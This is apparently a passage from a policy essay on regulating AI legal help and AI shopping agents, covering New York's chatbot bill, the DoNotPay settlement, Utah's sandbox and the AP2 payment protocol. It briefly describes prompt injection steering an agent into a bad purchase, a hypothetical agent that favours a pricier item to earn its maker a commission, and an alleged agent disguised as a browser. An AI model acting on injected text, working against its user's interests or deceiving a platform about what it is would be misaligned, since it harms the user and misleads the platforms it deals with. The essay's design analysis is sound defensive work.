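Both versions exempt developers that license chatbot technology to others. If a hospital runs a chatbot on OpenAI's model, the hospital, not OpenAI, is liable. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, objects in Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the exemption spares the company with the most control over the model's behaviour. He names ChatGPT as an example of an exempt model, but OpenAI runs ChatGPT itself and would be liable for what ChatGPT told its users.

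The original bill did not define "substantive". Roberts called the term vague, and Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* predicted that courts would find it hard to apply. The word may matter less than they feared, because the bill covered an answer only if a human would need a licence to give it. New York lets anyone publish a general guide to the law. A chatbot could therefore have explained how long creditors have to sue, but its proprietor would have risked liability if it told a user that a particular debt was too old to sue over.

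Roberts also calls it unworkable to ask how the law would apply if the chatbot were human. But Escher and colleagues' annotators made much the same comparison. They judged chatbot answers against court cases about unlicensed humans, and they usually agreed with each other. New York's definition of legal practice, which the bill left unchanged, is more uncertain.

The original bill ruled out disclaimers as a defence for the same reason that they don't protect a human. Someone who says "I'm not a lawyer" and then advises on a lawsuit still breaks New York's rules, because bad advice can lose the case whether or not the client knew who gave it. The clause has a different effect in the amended bill. If an app displayed a notice that its characters are AI, and one of them then told a user that it was an attorney and gave a bar number, the notice would not excuse the operator.

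Critics of the original also worried about people without lawyers. Roberts expected companies to disable any feature that resembled legal help, which would burden people representing themselves the most and give lawyers a windfall. Perkins Coie thought the threat of private lawsuits might lead companies to restrict or abandon legal and health chatbots.

Gonzalez (2026), in *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*, had already said that users could still get general information and advice from a chatbot that did not present itself as a licensed professional. She compared a chatbot that falsely claims to have a medical licence to a person who pretends to be a doctor. But the text then before the Senate applied whether or not a chatbot claimed to be licensed. The May amendment brought the bill close to her description but removed the private right to damages, which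 she had defended in the same statement.

The bill has since stalled. A committee approved the original version 6–0 in February 2026, according to StateScoop. LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) records that the Senate sent the amended bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June, as it had the original a year earlier. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still listed it there on 20 November. The two-year session ends in December, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

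### Laws against posing as a professional

Other states have already enacted narrower rules for health care. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI developers and deployers to use titles or phrases that falsely imply a system has a health-care licence or that a licensed human is giving the advice. Oregon's HB 2748 stops AI systems from using nursing titles such as "registered nurse". Illinois went further in August 2025 with a law that reserves therapy itself for licensed professionals. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but a company may not offer an AI therapist to the public, even if it tells users plainly that the therapist is software.

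A ban on chatbots posing as lawyers is easier to enforce than a ban on chatbots giving legal advice, since an investigator can ask a chatbot whether it is a lawyer and record the answer. It also lets people keep asking chatbots for help. But it doesn't address bad advice from a chatbot that identifies itself as a chatbot. Nippon Life's complaint doesn't allege that ChatGPT claimed to be a lawyer, so a law like the amended New York bill would probably not have covered Dela Torre's conversations.

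General consumer law can deal with some exaggerated claims without a new statute. DoNotPay promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, announced a complaint alleging that the service was not an adequate substitute for a human lawyer. It also alleged that DoNotPay had neither tested whether its documents and advice matched a lawyer's nor hired lawyers to check them. In letters to people who commented on the proposed settlement, the FTC listed two other claims it considered false or misleading: that the service could check a small business's website for legal violations using only the customer's email address, and that a general subscription included certain features that it lacked.

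DoNotPay settled the FTC's allegations without admitting or denying them, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. The FTC's commissioners approved the final order 5–0 on 16 January 2025. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has enough evidence that it does.

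The FTC's order against DoNotPay only requires the company to have evidence for a particular kind of advertising claim. It does not stop DoNotPay from selling legal help, and the FTC did not accuse the company of practising law without a licence. A competitor with equally poor software could avoid a similar order by promising less.

### Free speech and the Upsolve case

The US Constitution may limit how far states can go beyond banning false claims. The volunteers in Kaplan's case were to work with Upsolve, a non-profit that challenged New York's rules in 2022. Upsolve wanted to train them to give free advice on the one-page form that people in the state can use to respond to a debt-collection lawsuit. The form has boxes to tick, some of which use terms such as "laches", a defence based on the creditor's unreasonable delay. The volunteers would follow a guide that outside experts had reviewed,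 and would promise to respect lawyers' rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Both sides agreed that giving this advice would be unauthorised practice.

The First Amendment generally protects speech more strongly against laws that target its topic or message. The state must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is hard to do. Other laws that restrict speech need only advance an important interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary. The first judge in the case applied the harder test and temporarily barred the state from enforcing its rules against the programme.

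The Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), a federal appeals ruling, overturned that order. The court agreed that the volunteers' advice was speech, but held that the easier test applies and told the lower court to use it. New York's rules treat people who advise creditors the same as those who advise debtors, and they leave everyone free to discuss the law in general.

When the case returned to the lower court, Kaplan ruled for New York without considering evidence. Kaplan noted that Upsolve could publish its guide online, and that its volunteers could qualify for an exemption after two semesters of law school if they joined an approved programme run by lawyers. Lighter training requirements could perhaps protect the public, but under the easier test New York did not have to choose the least restrictive rule.

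The Institute for Justice (2026), which represents Upsolve, objects that by this reasoning no evidence could show that such a law restricts too much speech. This reading is fair because Kaplan wrote that no outside evidence could show that New York's requirements for lawyers were too burdensome. The Supreme Court declined to hear Upsolve's challenge to the appeal ruling. Shapiro writes in *Amicus Brief* that the case is now back at the Second Circuit, where the main question is whether the state must prove that advice like Upsolve's harms anyone.

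These rulings concern human volunteers, but the same distinction between general guidance and individual advice would also limit chatbots. A website may publish Upsolve's guide, but a chatbot that asks when a debtor last made a payment and then recommends which box to check gives the kind of individual advice that New York reserves for lawyers. People who cannot apply the guide to their own case need that advice most. The Second Circuit also left open how the First Amendment applies to drafting court documents, which was much of what Dela Torre allegedly used ChatGPT for.

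An AI company claiming First Amendment protection would also have to explain whose speech a chatbot's answers are. OpenAI might find it awkward to claim that protection for ChatGPT's legal advice after arguing that ChatGPT has no legal knowledge and only predicts words. It could instead rely on users' right to receive information. Laws against posing as a licensed professional are easier to defend, because the First Amendment gives little protection to fraud or misleading advertising.

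The answer may also vary by region. The Second Circuit's opinion mentions an August 2025 ruling in which the Seventh Circuit, whose decisions bind the Chicago court in the OpenAI case, found that a licensing law restricting speech failed even the easier test. If appeals courts begin to demand evidence of harm, states that want to reserve advice for humans will have to show how often chatbots give damaging answers, and AI companies will be able to respond with their own test results.

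## The case for regulating harm instead of entry

Some advocates of AI legal help think states should have to show evidence of harm before they restrict any tool. Under this approach, nobody would need a licence to offer an AI representative, and states would intervene when a system misleads or harms its users. Maya Markovich, who heads the Justice Technology Association, a group for companies that sell legal tools to the public, has developed the idea as it applies to law.

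### What would replace the licence

In *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services*, Markovich (2026) proposes keeping unauthorised-practice rules for people who represent others in court, because courts need to control who appears before them. For software, regulators would ask whether a tool misleads users, performs as advertised, has clearly disclosed limits and causes demonstrable harm. Companies that made certain disclosures would have a safe harbour, which would protect them from prosecution while they met its conditions. The law of fraud, negligence and false advertising would cover the rest.

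Markovich (2025) argues in *Scaling Justice* that regulators should have to show with data that legal technology companies cause harm. They would also have to consider whether a new rule would reduce the supply of help. If privacy or security turned out to be a problem, regulators could then introduce certification for that problem. But the companies hold most of the data, and a regulator can't count bad answers in conversations it never sees. Even under this approach, companies would need some duty to keep records and report errors.

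Andrew Ferguson, an FTC commissioner, made a similar argument when he voted for the DoNotPay settlement. He doubted that aggressively enforcing lawyers' monopoly would serve the public if a company built a system that gave accurate advice, or honestly advertised a less capable one. On this view, customers should be free to buy a mediocre tool if they know it is mediocre.

Texas has had a rule of this kind since 1999, when its legislature responded to a federal court order against a program called Quicken Family Lawyer. Software is outside the state's definition of legal practice if it includes a clear and conspicuous statement that it is not a substitute for an attorney's advice. Legislators wrote the rule for programs that filled in forms, and it is less certain how it applies to a chatbot that assesses a user's case.

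Supporters also point to tools that never reach the public. Colin Rule, who runs an online dispute-resolution company, left one state's market as soon as its bar sent him a letter about unauthorised practice, according to Butler's *How AI-powered access to justice is impacting unauthorized practice of law regulations* (2026). People don't complain about a service that has closed, so the harm from a strict entry rule is even harder to see than the harm from bad advice.

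### Compared with no help at all

The argument depends largely on how many people have nobody to advise them. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, surveyed more than 5,000 adults for *The Justice Gap* (2022). It found that 74% of low-income households had faced at least one civil legal problem in the previous year. Low-income people got no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of the problems that substantially affected them, and they had looked for legal help with only about a quarter of those problems. Markovich gives the 92% as a share of low-income people, but it is a share of problems.

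Butler concludes that comparing an AI tool with a lawyer is a mistake because most people are choosing between the tool and nothing. Bonardi and Branting also ask what the tool should be compared with, but they raise the possibility that wrong advice leaves someone worse off than no advice. How likely that is depends on what happens to a person who does nothing.

Their pass-mark formula, B / (A + B), shows how much this matters. In the invented cases below, A is the gain from correct advice compared with doing nothing, and B is the loss from wrong advice.

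| Situation | If the person does nothing | Gain from correct advice (A) | Loss from wrong advice (B) | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A debtor has been sued for $3,000 | Loses the full $3,000 by default | $1,200 | $100 | 8% |
| A tenant with a broken heater is thinking of withholding rent | Keeps the home and stays cold | $300 | $6,000, because the landlord evicts | 95% |

The debtor is about to lose anyway, so even a poor tool is probably worth using. The tenant has a home to lose and needs a very good one. "Better than nothing" is therefore a harder standard to meet for people who are safe until they act than for people who are already losing. If Nippon Life's allegations are true, Graciela Dela Torre was safe until she acted, since she had already settled her claim and would have done better to leave it alone.

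For some legal problems, people who don't use an AI system can still get a lawyer. Many American lawyers take injury cases for a share of the winnings, so a person hurt in a car accident can often hire one without paying in advance. A chatbot that persuades that person to settle quickly may be taking the place of a lawyer.

### What competent help is worth

Randomised trials are the best evidence on the value of legal help, because chance, not the strength of the case, determines who gets a lawyer. *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants in New York City's Housing Court* (Seron et al., 2001) reports a randomised trial of 268 low-income tenants. Judges entered final judgments against 22% of the tenants with lawyers and 51% of those without.

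*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2013) reports a trial with about 130 households facing eviction in a Massachusetts district court. Legal aid lawyers offered one group full representation. The other group could get only limited help, such as a session on how to fill in the court forms. About two-thirds of the first group kept their homes, compared with about one-third of the second. Payments and waived rent were worth an average of 9.4 months' rent to the first group and 1.9 months' rent to the second.

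The limited help in that trial, which resembles what simpler AI tools provide, left many tenants much worse off than a lawyer would have. But a companion trial in a nearby housing court found no clear difference between full representation and a day's help from a lawyer. *Randomized Evidence in Legal Assistance* (Greiner and Pattanayak, 2012) studied about 200 appeals over unemployment benefits and found that an offer of help from Harvard law students had no clear effect on who won and delayed decisions by about two weeks.

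Competent help can therefore keep someone in their home in one court and change little in another. None of these trials included an AI tool, and modern chatbots can answer follow-up questions and draft arguments, which a class on court forms can't do. A trial that randomly assigned tenants a chatbot, a lawyer or neither would test the access-to-justice argument directly.

### What licensing has done for human services

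If entry rules for people did little good, there would be less reason to extend them to software. Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote *The Licensing Racket*, blames problems with American licensing on who sits on the boards. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), she says most board members belong to the profession they regulate. In her view, they know the work very well but aren't experts in the effects of regulation, and they don't see how it slows the adoption of technology.

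Her example is a Tennessee start-up that made facial recognition software so schools and hospitals could keep out known sex offenders. The state's board of alarm installers decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to need a licence. Getting one would have taken months, and competitors caught up. Her criticism is strongest against self-regulation. Licences could still be required by a board of consumers, economists and software testers, or by a regulator like the FCA, which is not run by financial advisers.

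*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) compares occupations that some states license and others don't. By its estimates, licensing an occupation raises wages by about 15% and reduces employment by about 29%. Consumers value licensed services more highly, which offsets about 80% of the higher prices they pay. Workers and consumers together still lose about 12% of the value that the occupation would otherwise create.

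Other studies look for changes in quality:

- Farronato and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied an online platform for home repairs. Stricter licensing went with higher prices and less competition, but not with better reviews or more repeat customers.
- Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, compared states that let nurse practitioners work more independently with states that kept them under doctors. Stricter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3–16%, with no detectable effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums.
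- Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health*, used the different dates on which American states and cities began to license midwives between 1900 and 1940. Licensing reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%.

The midwives are the best example of a licence that worked. Many had no training before the laws took effect, and their mistakes could kill. The nurses were already qualified, so the stricter rules added cost without a visible gain. AI systems could resemble either group, depending on how good they already are at the task. None of this research covers lawyers. Every state licenses them, so researchers have no unlicensed state for comparison.

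Financial advisers are a useful test of entry rules because they have all passed an entry exam. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) uses FINRA's public records to follow about 1.2 million brokers and advisers from 2005 to 2015. Its definition of misconduct includes regulatory penalties, dismissals over alleged wrongdoing, and customer disputes that ended in a payment. About 7% of advisers had at least one such record, and roughly a third of those had more than one. At some of the largest firms, the share with a record was above 15%.

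These figures show that an exam doesn't guarantee honest service, but not that it is useless, because nobody knows how advisers would have behaved without one. Relying on punishment after the event also looks less promising, since about half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those found another in the industry within a year. Misconduct was more common where customers were older or less educated, and so perhaps less able to check an adviser's record. Anyone could look up that record for free, in a database that exists because advisers have to register.

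### Utah's legal sandbox

Utah has tried to regulate legal services by measuring harm. In August 2020 its Supreme Court opened a sandbox that let companies apply for waivers of the rules on who may own a law firm and who may practise law. This is not the sandbox that later admitted Doctronic. Companies still needed permission to enter, but the court meant to judge them afterwards by what happened to their customers.

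According to IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver, officials in Utah's legal sandbox assumed that a service became riskier as lawyers became less involved, and graded services accordingly. They first called the grades "risk levels" and later renamed them "innovation levels", partly because "risk" sounded negative. The table combines the rules as of February 2025 with January 2024 counts from *An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025).

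| Level | Typical service | Checks after entry | Authorised companies | Services delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Lawyers in a firm that non-lawyers partly own | Data every three months | 37 | 32,316 |
| Moderate | A non-lawyer or software, with a Utah lawyer overseeing quality | Monthly data; audit if the court asks | 14 | 43,900 |
| High | A non-lawyer or software, with little or no lawyer involvement | Monthly data; audit after 20–30 cases | 0 | 0 |

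The sandbox had received 105 applications by then. Its companies had delivered 76,216 services, most often in business, immigration and military matters, and had drawn 14 complaints. Nine of those complaints, or one for every 8,468 services, alleged one of three defined harms: a wrong legal result, a failure to use one's rights because of ignorance or bad advice, or the purchase of an unnecessary service. Cornett and colleagues also give a rate of one complaint of any kind per 4,011 services, but their own count of 14 complaints works out to one per 5,444.

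The rate had been higher earlier. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) reported six harm complaints by June 2022, or one per 3,892 services. Only three more arrived over roughly the next 53,000 services. The companies may have improved, but their work also shifted away from wills and towards business and immigration.

IAALS designed the model that Utah adapted, so it has some stake in the results it evaluates. Its *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* estimates that the sandbox produced between $1.17 and $1.71 of social value for each dollar invested in its first three years. But the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026), which is planning what should follow the sandbox, found in February that no firm with non-lawyer owners had shown a measurable effect on access to justice.

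The sandbox never tested software working without a lawyer, which is its main limitation as evidence about AI. Officials authorised one high-level company, but it withdrew before opening. Lawyers or their staff, sometimes using document software, delivered about 80% of the services. The low complaint rate is therefore mostly evidence about lawyers in firms with unusual owners.

The court also kept changing the rules. It had committed to judging companies by their results, but it went back to deciding in advance who could enter. In 2021 it extended the pilot from two years to seven. In March 2023 it introduced fees and began to require companies to show that they would reach underserved communities, and for a time the sandbox stopped accepting applications. In September 2024 the court told officials to resume processing applications, required the communities to be in Utah, and excluded for-profit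 companies that offered immigration services, which had been the second most common type of work that January.

The pilot is due to end in autumn 2027, and Utah may then stop vetting software. A working group of the Utah Supreme Court Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform (2026) has produced a draft, dated 26 August 2026, that would exempt AI legal tools from the unauthorised-practice rules if they carried conspicuous notices. The notices would have to state that the tool is not an attorney, that it can make mistakes, and that what users type is not confidential and could be used in litigation. Users could still sue over harm.

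The draft's main objection to vetting is practical. Two employees and a volunteer board, with no technology experts, had to assess every applicant to the sandbox. Utah's AI policy office has five staff for three companies. The most capable tools reached the public in 2025 without anyone's permission. But in February the same committee had warned against relying only on complaints and lawsuits. The August draft would add little to them except the notices.

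### What complaint figures miss

Clients often can't recognise bad advice, and some mistakes take years to appear. A faulty will causes no trouble until the person who made it dies. Even people who suspect bad advice may not know where to report it.

If one in a hundred people harmed by Utah's companies complained, the nine complaints would represent 900 harmful services, or 1.2% of the total. If one in ten complained, they would represent 90, or 0.12%. The complaints are consistent with both rates, and a regulator might accept the lower rate but not the higher one.

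*Relation between Malpractice Claims and Adverse Events Due to Negligence* (Localio et al., 1991) measured this gap in medicine by comparing the hospital records of more than 30,000 New York patients with later malpractice claims. Reviewers identified 280 patients injured by negligent treatment. Only eight of them had filed a claim, or about 1.5% after adjustment for the sampling. Filing a complaint is much easier than suing, so Utah's figures may be more complete than that.

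Expert audits can find errors that clients miss. Utah's auditors, lawyers in the relevant field, reviewed about 20 case files for each company they checked, with the client's identity removed. Three audits found no material or substantial harm. With no serious errors in about 60 files, the true rate could still be as high as about 5%, at 95% confidence, so the audits were too few to be conclusive.

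Utah's figure also has no good equivalent for lawyers. The August draft points out that complaints to a hotline about a few companies aren't comparable with bar complaints or malpractice suits against thousands of lawyers. Neither supporters nor opponents of the sandbox can therefore show whether it was safer or more dangerous than ordinary practice. To judge AI tools by harm, regulators will need experts to review a random sample of real cases, whether or not anyone has complained.

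### When compensation comes too late

Supporters of licensing reply that some losses can't be repaired. A family that loses its home through bad advice might win damages two years later, but by then it would have moved and the children may have changed schools. A court can rarely reopen a case on the grounds that a litigant trusted a chatbot.

Small losses may not be worth suing over. A tenant who loses a $1,500 deposit because a chatbot gave her the wrong deadline would have to prove that the advice was negligent, that she relied on it and that she would otherwise have got the deposit back. If she has a 70% chance on each point, her claim against the chatbot's maker is worth about $515, before court fees and time off work. The August draft concedes that people who represent themselves may be unable to afford such a case. The company's terms may also rule out liability, though Lucian Pera,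 an expert on legal ethics, told the committee that some of these waivers may break state consumer law.

A company that expects few lawsuits also has less reason to prevent errors. If one victim in fifty sues and wins, the company pays for about 2% of the harm it causes. Steven Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argues that liability works badly when wrongdoers can escape suit or can't afford the damages, and better when companies know more about the risks than regulators do. Liability also saves the cost of inspecting companies that do no harm. Both sets of conditions apply to AI representatives. Developers understand their models better than a state bar does, and Utah could not afford thorough vetting. But victims often don't know that they have a claim, and a small start-up might be unable to pay for a widespread error.

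Public enforcement can help when losses are so small that few people would sue. Betterment's customers lost about $160 per account on average, and the SEC recovered money for them as a group. In that case a coding fault affected many accounts, and a registered firm had the records. Legal advice depends on each person's facts, so investigators would find it harder to prove that thousands of users suffered the same wrong.

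Colorado's non-prosecution policy, a three-year pilot, combines the two approaches. A company is safe from prosecution if, among other conditions, a lawyer supervises the service or checks its quality, users acknowledge its limits and there is no evidence that it has harmed or deceived anyone. The policy excludes matters that involve incarceration, juvenile detention, personal safety or custody, where a mistake may be impossible to undo, but it does not exclude eviction.

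## Verifying an agent's identity and instructions in commerce

Payment companies are building systems that verify which AI agent is acting, whom it acts for and what it may spend. Nobody needs a licence to offer a shopping agent, and a shopper, unlike a tenant facing eviction, can undo most mistakes by returning the goods.

People are already buying things through AI agents. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) reports that ten million people in the United States downloaded Meta's Muse agent within 40 days, that shopping was its most common use, and that purchases averaged over $200. Many consumers still want to approve payments themselves. In a survey reported in *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (PYMNTS, 2026), 56% of respondents would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

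### One purchase, step by step

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. It has since donated the protocol to an industry standards body, the FIDO Alliance, and released version 0.2, which lets an agent buy while its user is away. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes a sample order for a pair of "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" trainers at $199. With the user absent, such a purchase runs as follows:

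1. The user tells the agent what she wants. The agent drafts two mandates. One lists the acceptable items and shops, and the other says who may receive the money and sets a maximum of $200.
2. A screen run by ordinary code, not a language model, shows her the drafts. She approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and the software adds a digital signature, which lets others detect any later change. The signed mandates work only with this agent's own digital key. In the sample, they expire after an hour.
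3. The agent fills a basket. The shop returns a signed description of the order, with the price and a 30-day return policy.
4. The agent signs two final mandates for this exact order. Each contains a code calculated from the shop's description, so the code no longer matches if anyone changes the order.
5. The user's digital wallet, and sometimes the card network, checks the payment against her limits and releases a token that stands in for her card number.
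6. The shop checks that the order matches the approved items and shops. It must reject a mandate containing a limit it doesn't recognise, and it can then ask the user to approve the order herself.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment. The processor and the shop each issue a signed receipt.

In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what each company saw. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep them, how a dispute should proceed or who should pay. Lumar's *AP2* described adoption as "early pilots" in July 2026, so there is also little practical experience to draw on.

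The signature also may not prove that the user herself approved the order, because AP2 lets the company that supplies the agent sign on her behalf. The key in the sample order is labelled as an agent provider's. A shop that accepts a mandate signed this way relies on that company to have obtained the user's consent. If the user later disputes what she approved, the main evidence will be a mandate that the same company drafted, showed to her and signed.

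AP2 is built on the assumption that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or message takes control of a model. It therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and requires ordinary code to do all the checking. The protocol doesn't try to ensure that an agent chooses well, but if a malicious page persuades the agent to choose a bad product, the mandate is supposed to limit the damage.

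Version 0.2 defines ten kinds of limit. Two cover acceptable items and shops. The other eight cover the payment: the amount, the total budget, how often the agent may pay, the dates, the recipients, the payment methods, the companies that may initiate the payment, and the link to a particular order. Developers can add new limits if they specify how a program should test them, which is harder for "comfortable for someone with wide feet" than for "under $200."

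### Limits that last for months

A budget is harder to enforce across several purchases. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a shopper who lets an agent spend up to $300 a month on groceries. The first three orders may stay within the budget, but a fourth could exceed it even though the card is still valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. A shop that sees only its own order can't tell that the budget has been exceeded.

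AP2 has a budget limit, but someone has to track spending against it. To address this need, EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards behind card payments, has drafted a framework for "Intent Services". Shops, banks and card networks could use these services to register what a consumer authorised, look it up and update it over time. EMVCo may later add ways to identify agents and flag the payments they make.

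A bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). If a customer complains that her agent bought too much, the bank can't tell from the card record whether the agent exceeded its instructions or she changed her mind.

### How the main schemes compare

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, the card network first decides which agents to admit. A Visa-approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website, and the shop checks the signature against a list of keys that Visa maintains. Mastercard registers agents and gives them tokens tied to the permissions the cardholder has granted. Mastercard has since published an open standard for recording what the user authorised because, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify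 AI Agent Transactions*, intent becomes unclear when an agent acts on instructions that are hours or days old.

OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol for purchases inside ChatGPT. The buyer confirms the order, and the AI platform passes the shop a payment token that works only for that shop, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The protocol has no central list of approved agents. The table shows AP2's current version and the basic designs that Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe launched in 2025.

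| | Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | Mastercard Agent Pay | OpenAI and Stripe's protocol | Google's AP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who admits agents | Visa | Mastercard | Each shop decides which AI platforms to sell through | Nobody centrally; shops may set their own conditions |
| What the scheme verifies | The agent's signature, and whether it is browsing or paying | The agent's registration and the cardholder's permissions | The token's shop, amount and expiry | The signed limits and the exact order |
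| Who bears a loss | Existing card rules decide | Existing card rules decide | The shop is the seller and handles returns; existing payment rules decide the rest | AP2 supplies evidence but doesn't decide |
| Published test of how well the agent shops | None | None | None | None |

Card networks sometimes apply a "liability shift", which moves the cost of fraud from one party to another when a payment meets certain conditions. For example, a shop usually bears the loss when somebody uses a stolen card online, but the bank usually does if the purchase passed an extra identity check. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* reports that no such shift exists yet for purchases by agents. American Express has promised to back purchases that registered agents make for its cardholders, which gives consumers a reason to prefer a registered agent.

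PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are already working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared "know your agent" protocol. A common identity check would save an agent's maker from registering separately with each network, but it would not show whether the agent shops well.

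### Whose contract it is

A person who uses software to make a contract is generally bound by it. In the United States, every state except New York has adopted the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. The act allows two such programs to form a contract even if no human knew about it or read the terms. Federal law similarly forbids courts to reject a contract merely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

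These statutes avoid the dispute over whether software can be an agent under the Restatement. A court only has to decide whose program it was, not whether the program consented to anything or owed its user loyalty. The same approach works against companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements (cited in Blycha, Myint and colleagues, *Law at the Speed of AI*, 2026).

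Under the 1999 act, someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the mistake and they promptly report it and return the goods. This protection covers a person's mistakes in dealing with the other side's software, but not mistakes made by the buyer's own software.

The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system to take them, even if the result was unexpected. But the other party can't rely on an action if they knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it.

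The Singapore case *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020) shows why the safeguard might matter. A fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led a trading program to sell ether at about 250 times the market price. The exchange cancelled the trades, and the program's owner sued. The Court of Appeal considered what the programmer knew when writing the software, and upheld the trades because the programmer had not foreseen the error. Under the model law, a court could also ask whether the owner should have realised that the buyers did not expect such a price, which might have given the buyers a better case.

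Consumers' agents are also usually supplied by another company, which may earn money from what the agent buys. The European Law Institute, an independent body that proposes legal reforms, addressed this in its 2025 principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. The principles also attribute the assistant's actions to the consumer. In return, consumers keep their usual legal protections, suppliers must disclose conflicts of interest, and traders may not manipulate the assistant. These principles come closer than the American rules to the duties a human representative owes, but they are not law.

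### Within the limit, but the wrong shoes

Suppose the buyer in AP2's sample order needs shoes for a muddy hill race on Saturday and tells her agent to spend no more than $200. The agent picks the gold trainers, a fashion shoe with smooth soles. Its draft mandate lists the shoes by name, and she approves it without looking closely. She discovers the mistake when the parcel arrives on Friday.

Every AP2 check succeeds. The signatures are valid, the item and shop are on her list, $199 is below the limit, and the mandate has not expired. The agent made its mistake at the first step, translating "shoes for a muddy race" into a product code. AP2 leaves that translation to the agent, so the later checks compare the order with a mandate that is already wrong.

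The record could even weaken her position. Without it, she might have argued that she never agreed to buy these trainers, but the shop can now produce a signed mandate that names them. The American statutes bind her to the purchase, and the UNCITRAL safeguard wouldn't help because the shop had no reason to suspect that she wanted something else.

US federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit-card use to $50, but a use is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A purchase within a mandate the cardholder approved will rarely count as unauthorised. If the agent had spent $400, more than the mandate allowed, she would have a better argument that the purchase was unauthorised, though the shop might reply that she gave the agent apparent authority by letting it use her card.

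Her practical remedy is to return the shoes under the shop's 30-day policy. The mistake might then cost her $10 in postage, and she would still have run a race in unsuitable shoes. In the European Union, she could cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason. She could also claim against the company that supplied the agent, but few people would sue over $10.

A less obvious failure is disloyalty. Suppose she had approved two pairs, one at $120 and one at $199, and either would have suited her. The agent's maker earns a 5% commission, or $6 on the cheaper pair and $9.95 on the more expensive one. An agent that favours the more expensive pair costs her an extra $79 to earn its maker an extra $3.95. The mandate and receipts would show that the purchase was within her instructions, but not that the agent had passed over a cheaper pair.

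A seller can also benefit from knowing a buyer's spending limit. AP2 sends the maximum price to the wallet and the payment processor rather than directly to the shop, which might otherwise raise its prices to the $200 limit. But a shop that processes its own payments could learn the limit after the sale and use it the next time she buys. Experiments are needed to find out whether an agent can bargain well without revealing such information, because signatures cannot establish this.

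### Certified agents and platform access

A verified mandate is of little use if a website blocks the agent that holds it. In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, alleging that the agent had disguised itself as an ordinary browser. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) propose certification to settle such conflicts. They ask who should decide whether people may use software for tasks they can already do by hand in their own accounts.

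In an economic model with a user, an agent's maker and a platform, a platform that can veto automation can protect its security, but it can also wait until the other two have invested and then demand a share of the gains. The other two expect this, so they invest too little. Giving the user an unconditional right to delegate reduces this problem, but the agent's maker may then neglect risks that fall on others, such as leaks of third parties' data.

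A simplified example, not from the paper, shows how the veto discourages investment. Suppose an improvement would cost the agent's maker $4 and create $10 of value for the three parties to share. With a platform veto, all three must cooperate to gain anything. The model gives each party its Shapley value, which is the average amount it adds across every order in which the three could join. Each gets $3.33, so the maker won't spend $4. If the user and the maker could obtain $6 of the $10 without the platform, the maker would get $4.33 and the improvement would go ahead.

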